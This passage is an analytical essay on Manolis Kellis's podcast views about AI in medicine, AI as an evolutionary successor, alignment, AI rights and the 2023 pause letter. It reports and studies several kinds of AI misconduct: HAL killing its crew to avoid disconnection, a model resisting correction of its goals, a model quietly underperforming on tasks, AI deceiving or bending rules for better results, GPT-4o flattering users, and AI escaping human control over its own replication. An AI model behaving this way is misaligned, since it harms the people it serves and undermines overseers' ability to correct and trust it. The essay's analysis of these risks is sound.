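In the 2020 episode on disease, AI was one item in a list of useful technologies. By 2023 Kellis was using it to combine genetic variants, gene activity in single cells, protein structures and patients' records, so that patterns in one kind of data could help explain another. According to MIT CSAIL's *The Revolutionary Potential of AI with CSAIL Professor Manolis Kellis*, the aim of this research is to understand individual genetics more deeply and target treatments accordingly.

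In episode 373, he described a modular approach to treating disease. A diagnosis such as Alzheimer's covers several disturbed processes, or hallmarks, and patients differ in which ones they have. One patient's main problem might be an immune problem in the brain, while another's might be how brain cells handle fats. Doctors would choose a drug for each hallmark a patient has, and could use the same drug for a different disease that shares the hallmark. This extends his 2020 case for a unified map of disease, but it is more modest than a single theory because it only requires diseases to share some hallmarks.

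Testing such treatments would be difficult. Ten hallmarks, each present or absent, give 1,024 possible profiles, too many to run a clinical trial for each. Researchers would have to test the drugs separately and assume that they work much the same way in combination, though drugs often interact. Kellis had also warned in episode 133 that a drug can hit the intended gene and still do harm. AI might help predict which combinations are risky, but researchers would still have to check the predictions in patients.

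### The next layer

Kellis also placed AI in the history of life. He argued that evolution builds by adding to what it already has, so the human body still contains traces of its single-celled ancestors, and the neocortex works alongside much older parts of the brain. Evolution has also become better at evolving, because later organisms can change in complex ways and still function. Now humans are using their intelligence to build something more capable than themselves, so the next round of evolution could be "self-replicating AI". Unlike in earlier rounds, the creators would still be present, as guides and partners.

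For the argument to work, "self-replicating" has to mean that AI designs and trains its own successors. Copying a model's file is not enough, since any computer can do that exactly.

Calling AI the next stage also assumes that life has been heading somewhere, presumably towards better information processing. There is some support for this. Bacteria can follow a trail of sugar, animals with eyes can react to things far away, and people can plan for events they won't live to see. Stephen Jay Gould offered a different explanation in *Full House* (1996). Life began about as simple as it could be, so random change had room to produce more complex forms but hardly any room for simpler ones. The maximum complexity of living things will therefore tend to rise over time, even if selection doesn't generally favour complexity. Most organisms are still microbes. Kellis himself had given a counterexample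 in episode 142, the dinosaurs, which never developed minds like ours.

His two main ideas are also in tension. If evolution always builds on older layers, a system with only the newest layer departs from how evolution works. Kellis could reply that AI's older layers lie outside it, in the people who write its training data, make its chips and keep its power stations running. In the terms he used in 2020, AI receives humanity's horizontal inheritance without the vertical one. This is probably the best version of his argument, and it gives AI a practical reason to work with people, though that reason would weaken as AI took over those tasks.

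Kellis's picture of AI helping to build its successors is already accurate for much of the daily work of AI development. AI writes much of the code at the companies that develop it, though people still supply at least some of the new ideas.

### Does selection apply to AI?

Whether AI is evolving in the biological sense is a separate question with a standard test. In AI Podcast Clips' *Eric Weinstein*, an excerpt from another interview with Fridman, the mathematician Eric Weinstein says selection requires variation within a population, heritability, and differential success. He applies these criteria to software and argues that artificial life already exists and is frightening enough without general intelligence.

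AI development meets all three conditions, at least loosely. Companies train many models that differ in their data, design and behaviour. A new model inherits code, data and often text generated by older ones. Models that customers like run on more machines and shape more successors, while companies retire the others. A small example is GPT-4o, which returned for a while because people had grown attached to it.

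Selection of this kind could work quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that 1% of AI agents have a trait that gets them copied 20% more often than the rest in every round of development. The trait would spread to half of all agents in about 25 rounds. At four rounds a year, that would take a little over six years, whereas 25 human generations take more than 600 years.

But the process differs from evolution in the wild. Engineers change models on purpose and borrow ideas freely from rival models, as if a horse could acquire a useful gene from a cow. Most importantly, people decide which models to keep. This is more like the breeding of pigeons and dogs, which Darwin used to introduce natural selection, than the spread of a virus.

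### Partners or competitors

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from much the same premise as Kellis but reaches a far more pessimistic conclusion. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, published a few weeks before the episode, he argues that competition will favour selfish AI. By "selfish" he means behaviour that helps a system spread at others' expense, with or without malice.

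In his account, companies and armies compete, and those that hand more decisions to AI move faster, so the rest have to follow. An AI agent that is willing to deceive or bend a rule has more options than one that isn't, and will sometimes get better results. Its owners keep and copy it, perhaps without knowing why it did well. As AI takes over more of AI development, people have fewer chances to correct the trend.

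Hendrycks also doubts that the usual causes of cooperation in nature would protect people. Animals help relatives because they share genes, but AI systems would have more in common with one another than with humans. Animals also return favours, which works only while each side has something to offer. An AI that thinks much faster than people and can do all their work may gain more by trading with other AIs. He doesn't regard the outcome as fixed, and proposes giving AI better motives, limiting what it can do, and building institutions that reward cooperation.

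Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich reply in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that Hendrycks is too quick to infer selfishness from selection. Breeders made dogs tamer than wolves, and buyers of AI may likewise prefer obedient, harmless systems. They agree with him about one case, in which AI "goes feral" and reproduces without human supervision.

Their comparison with dogs is reassuring only if people can see what they are selecting. A breeder can tell whether a dog bites, but an AI company mostly sees whether users are satisfied and tasks appear complete, and training on either signal can reward the wrong behavior. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had unintentionally made the model flatter its users, and attributed the problem partly to training on their thumbs-up ratings.

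Kellis's hopes for partnership face the same difficulty. Mitochondria are a good example of what a lasting partnership takes. They descend from bacteria that once lived independently. Over time they lost most of their genes, many of which moved to the cell's nucleus, and they can no longer reproduce outside the cell. A mitochondrion that ruins its host therefore usually ruins its own chances of reproducing. Conflict returns when their interests differ even slightly. Plants generally pass on mitochondria through seeds and not through pollen, and in many species some mitochondria carry genes that stop the plant from making pollen.

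Self-replication would separate the interests of AI and people much further. As long as people decide which systems to copy, a system that treats them badly risks having no successors. An AI that could build and run its successors without human help would no longer run that risk, even if its creators were still present, because they would have no say over what is copied. To get from his evolutionary argument to partnership, Kellis would need to show that people will keep control over copying, or that AI will still value them after they lose it.

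## The 2023 conversation: alignment, AI rights and a pause, and how audiences responded

### Alignment and obedience

Alignment is how well an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend or value. One question about alignment is whether AI would still value people after they lost control of it. In episode 373 of the Lex Fridman Podcast, Kellis distinguished alignment from obedience. An obedient system does what its user asks, even if the user wants help with a murder, while an aligned system would refuse that request.

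But a system that can refuse may refuse the wrong thing. Kellis compared this to the malfunction in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, in which the ship's computer, HAL 9000, kills four of the five astronauts aboard after learning that they may disconnect it. HAL does this for the sake of a mission that people gave it. In Arthur C. Clarke's novel, HAL breaks down because it has contradictory orders to give the crew accurate information and to hide the purpose of their voyage.

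Kellis concluded that people must choose an AI's objectives carefully and leave room to revise them. He also thought that an intelligent system might have to give up some consistency to be creative. If so, its past behaviour would be a poorer guide to what it will do next, and its objectives would matter even more.

An AI that can rewrite its own goals may drop the ones that protect people. If people revise its goals instead, the AI has to accept a change that its current goals give it a reason to resist. It therefore has to remain somewhat obedient, at least to those responsible for correcting it, until they have good grounds to trust its values. Hospitals similarly supervise junior surgeons closely at first and less as their record grows.

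An aligned system that disobeys also has to be honest about it, because people can argue with an open refusal but may never notice if the system quietly does poor work on a task that conflicts with its values.

### Raising an AI

Kellis suggested thinking of AI as a growing child or a partner rather than a tool. He hoped this would lead to better treatment of AI and perhaps to better alignment. According to the host of the Secure Talk Podcast, De Kai, who built an early online translator, makes a similar comparison in his book *Raising AI*, arguing that AIs are artificial children who need guidance.

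The comparison with parenting has strengths. Parents can't list everything they value as rules, so they teach by example and correction, and AI developers now do something similar. Good parents also expect their children to outgrow them and to disagree with them about some things, which fits Kellis's view that obedience is the wrong goal.

But parents rely partly on dispositions that children already have. In a 2006 experiment, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello found that eighteen-month-olds would pick up an object that a stranger had dropped, without being asked or rewarded. Children also become attached to their caregivers and care about their approval. These dispositions are part of the evolutionary baggage that Kellis says AI lacks.

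In 2005, David Hawes and Mark Dadds studied boys with conduct problems while their parents were learning new ways to manage them. Boys who showed little guilt or empathy responded less well to time-outs than the others, but rewards for good behaviour seemed to work about equally well for both groups. The result for rewards is somewhat encouraging for AI, because developers also train models largely by rewarding good answers. It is less encouraging about what happens when nobody is there to give the reward, which is when a parent relies on a child's conscience.

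In 2020, Kellis gave the example of an ancient Egyptian child who grows up today and turns out normal. That child has essentially the same biology as a modern one, so the example shows that culture can explain the differences between two human societies, but not that it would have the same effect on a mind without human emotions.

His best reply would be that emotions are only evolution's way of producing the dispositions that matter, and that developers can produce them by other means. Parents can't choose the temperament a child is born with, but developers can choose the examples a model learns from, test it in thousands of situations, then revise and retest it. The model also starts with an enormous record of people explaining why they forgave someone or felt ashamed, and could learn from it to act considerately even if it felt nothing.

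This reply is plausible, and most current models are polite and helpful most of the time. But developers mainly reward conduct they can see, which is partly how OpenAI ended up with a version of GPT-4o that flattered its users. For an AI's upbringing to work, developers would need some way to check why a model behaves well, so they could tell considerate behaviour from behaviour that merely pleases its graders.

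They would also have to do this quickly. A human childhood lasts long enough for parents to notice mistakes and correct them, and a young child can't overpower its parents. The physicist Max Tegmark, who also compares alignment to raising children, wrote in *Life 3.0* (2017) that there might be little time between an AI becoming clever enough to understand human goals and becoming able to resist being given them. He sees the comparison as a reason to slow down.

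### Consciousness and rights

Kellis and Fridman also discussed whether an AI could feel anything. This question relates to what the philosopher David Chalmers named the hard problem of consciousness, which is to explain why some physical processes come with experience, rather than what those processes do. Kellis regarded the problem as unsolved. Even if an AI imitates a person in pain very well, the imitation alone doesn't settle whether it suffers.

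He warned that if AI could suffer, people would be tempted to deny it, because admitting it would be expensive for everyone who profits from its work. He therefore wanted people to consider AI rights and aim for partnership and mutual trust rather than servitude.

This is in tension with his account of baggage. Kellis thought that a machine's declarations of love would be fake because it has no biological emotions, and the same reasoning suggests that its complaints would be fake too. He can avoid the contradiction by saying that AI would have rights only if it turned out to feel. Perhaps feeling doesn't require a body or a limbic system. Tegmark had suggested in his own interview with Fridman that month that experience might come from loops in how a system processes information, and a machine could have those without hormones.

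Another argument for treating AI well is practical and doesn't depend on consciousness. If people want a powerful system to deal fairly with them, they may be wise to deal fairly with it first. This works between humans because people remember favours and resent abuse. It might work with AI if models have learned the same pattern from human writing, although a developer who could train the resentment out would have less reason to treat the system fairly.

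Companies have since begun to act on the question. In October 2026, Anthropic announced a ban on "sustained and needless abusive or cruel behavior" towards its models, Business Standard reported. The ban covers only extreme cases, and the company says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. TechSpot reported in December that he also thinks telling models in training that their welfare matters will make them very hard to control.

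Suleyman's objection about control applies even if he is wrong about consciousness. A model that has learned to regard its own interests as important has a motive to resist correction, which is the problem with HAL. But a rule for users doesn't have to teach a model anything about its own importance. Anthropic could forbid users from being cruel to models, in case models suffer, and still train the models to accept being changed or switched off.

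Stronger rights would be harder to reconcile with Kellis's wish to keep an AI's goals open to revision. Retraining an adult human against their will would be a grave wrong, and if an AI had the same right to its own mind, nobody could correct its goals without its consent. AIs can also be copied, and if every copy had a vote, whoever could afford the most computers could win an election. A right not to be tortured raises neither problem, so protections against suffering are probably the easiest place to begin.

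### The pause letter and Tegmark's case

The episode's longest section on AI is about halting its development. On 22 March 2023, a month before the episode, the Future of Life Institute published the pause letter. Its signatories called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be verifiable but, as Fortune (2023) noted, did not explain how to verify it. If the companies refused, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Aguirre (2024), in *The Pause Letter*, an anniversary note for the institute, reported more than 30,000 signatures.

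Fridman interviewed two prominent advocates of slowing down that spring. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has worked on alignment since 2001, appeared on 30 March. He had refused to sign the letter because he thought a six-month pause was far too little, and he wrote in *Time* that the world should shut down the training of such systems altogether. Tegmark, an MIT professor like Kellis and a co-founder of the institute that organised the letter, appeared on 13 April, eight days before Kellis.

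Tegmark argues that a company that slows down alone loses customers and staff to its rivals, so even executives who fear the technology keep going. He calls this trap Moloch, after Scott Alexander's essay about forces that push people into competition nobody wants. Appealing to the executives' conscience doesn't solve the problem because they may already agree. A pause that applied to every company would let each one slow down without losing customers and staff to the others.

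He also thinks the race has no winner. In an ordinary arms race, getting the weapon first is an advantage, but a superintelligent AI that escapes control threatens its builders along with everyone else. He calls this a "suicide race", according to *Max Tegmark*, Summify's outline of the interview. If he is right, the usual objection to a pause, that it would let China catch up, is much weaker, because a government has no reason to hurry towards something that would destroy it too.

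Tegmark considered the pause urgent because he feared that each AI model could help build a better successor, starting a series of improvements too rapid for safety research and law to keep up with. Models had begun to write code, and companies were connecting them to the internet and to other software. Tegmark wanted the pause to give researchers and governments time to agree on safety standards.

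The pause Tegmark wanted would have affected only the few organisations able to train models more powerful than GPT-4, which was less than his critics often supposed. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed the letter, wanted to halt the development and release of still more powerful models so that regulation could catch up. He told the World Economic Forum that people had wrongly taken the letter for a ban on AI research.

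### Kellis's answer

Kellis disagreed and wanted research to continue. He argued that a pause could backfire, because further work might make AI systems safer as well as more capable. He favoured transparency and open-source models, which would let many more people experiment with AI and learn how it behaves. He thought governments should make rules against specific harmful uses and leave the technology free to develop.

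Each part of this argument can be made stronger. A pause at GPT-4 would have left the world using GPT-4, which invented facts and was easy to trick. Some safety problems may also appear only in more advanced models, and researchers could not find those by studying GPT-4. And if AI helps find a treatment for Alzheimer's, patients will lose more memories for every month that a pause delays it.

The medical argument is weaker against the letter than against a general halt. The letter's signatories wanted laboratories to spend the six months making existing systems safer and more accurate. Most AI in biology, including models that predict the shapes of proteins, was much smaller than GPT-4 and could have continued as before. Kellis would have to argue that medicine needed the next large general model within the year.

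The argument about learning from advanced models can also be used both for and against a pause. If new problems keep appearing as models improve, researchers need access to those models, as Kellis says, but each new model may then bring a problem that nobody has prepared for. Whether it is better to go ahead depends on how bad the first failures are likely to be. Engineers made aircraft safer by studying crashes, which was possible because no crash destroyed the whole industry or its customers. Tegmark thinks a failure of superintelligent AI could leave no chance to learn from it and try again.

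Kellis's preference for regulating uses has a similar limit. It suits harms that begin with a person's decision, such as fraud, where the police can look for a culprit, but not harms that a system like HAL causes in pursuit of its own mission. Kellis took that danger seriously when he discussed alignment, so he needs some rule for how companies build and test such systems before anyone uses them. His own field has such a rule for new drugs, which companies may study freely in the laboratory but must show to be reasonably safe before selling.

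Later in 2023 Tegmark moved towards the same idea, saying that more powerful models should wait until they could meet agreed safety standards, and that agreeing on the standards would itself cause the pause. This is a better proposal than a fixed six months because it ties the delay to a result. It is still stricter than drug regulation, which doesn't stop a company from making a molecule, because Tegmark worries about what a very capable model might do before its release.

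Tegmark and Kellis disagreed most sharply over openness. Tegmark thought GPT-4 was already too dangerous to open-source, and compared doing so to publishing instructions for weapons. Kellis wanted openness so that more people could understand the models. The argument continued in 2026, when supporters of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, published a letter defending them. The programmer Simon Willison quoted its claim that such models let a broad community find vulnerabilities and develop safeguards. He also noted that Anthropic had not signed and had published its own response.

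Both sides have a point, but a company can later publish a model it has held back, while nobody can recall one that thousands of people have downloaded. The question about engineered pandemics that Kellis left unanswered in episode 113 applies here too. If a model could help someone design a deadly virus, a law against using it that way would do little to stop a person who was already planning mass murder. For most models the danger is much smaller, and openness may well be worth the risk.

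The pause did not happen. In Semafor's *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*, Tegmark later said, "I was never expecting there to actually be an immediate pause". His main aim had been to make people feel safe asking whether to slow down, and he was pleased by the US Senate hearings that followed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but one company's delay was not the coordinated halt Tegmark wanted and did not by itself produce common safety standards.

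By 2026 the idea had support inside the companies. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* quotes a letter in which employees of leading laboratories asked for preparations that would make it possible to slow development. OpenAI responded that AI might at some point accelerate so much that "the world will need to pace the rate of AI advancement". This response is closer to Tegmark's position than to Kellis's, although OpenAI placed the need in the future.

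Kellis has remained hopeful. In an interview with MIT CSAIL, he argued that artificial general intelligence had already arrived, and he opposed putting too many guardrails on AI. In *AI Today, Tomorrow, and Beyond*, a set of slides from September 2025, Kellis (2025) called AI the "best hope" for a list of crises that ran from loneliness to war. He also described current designs as limited and said that AI still needed better reasoning, fact-checking, transparency, fairness and common sense. The signatories of the pause letter wanted many of these improvements too, but Kellis expects them to come from continued progress.

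### How audiences responded

According to an index page for the Lex Fridman Podcast saved on 14 November 2025, episode 113 had 371,196 views and 8,155 likes on YouTube, or about 22 likes per thousand views, and the channel had 4.82 million subscribers. The view count excludes people who listened to the audio version, and a view can mean anything from a few minutes to the full two and a half hours.

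The most direct account of how audiences responded comes from Fridman. He opened episode 123 by saying that many MIT colleagues, along with former faculty and students, had written to him after the first conversation with some version of "Manolis is awesome, isn't he?" This is good evidence that people who knew Kellis liked him and enjoyed hearing him. People who found the episode dull or disagreed with Kellis were less likely to write to Fridman, and the messages came nearly three years before Kellis set out his views on superintelligent AI.

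Those views have drawn little published response. Tegmark and Yudkowsky were campaigning for particular policies, which reporters and politicians had to assess. Kellis was defending continued research, which was already happening, so his critics had no proposal to block.
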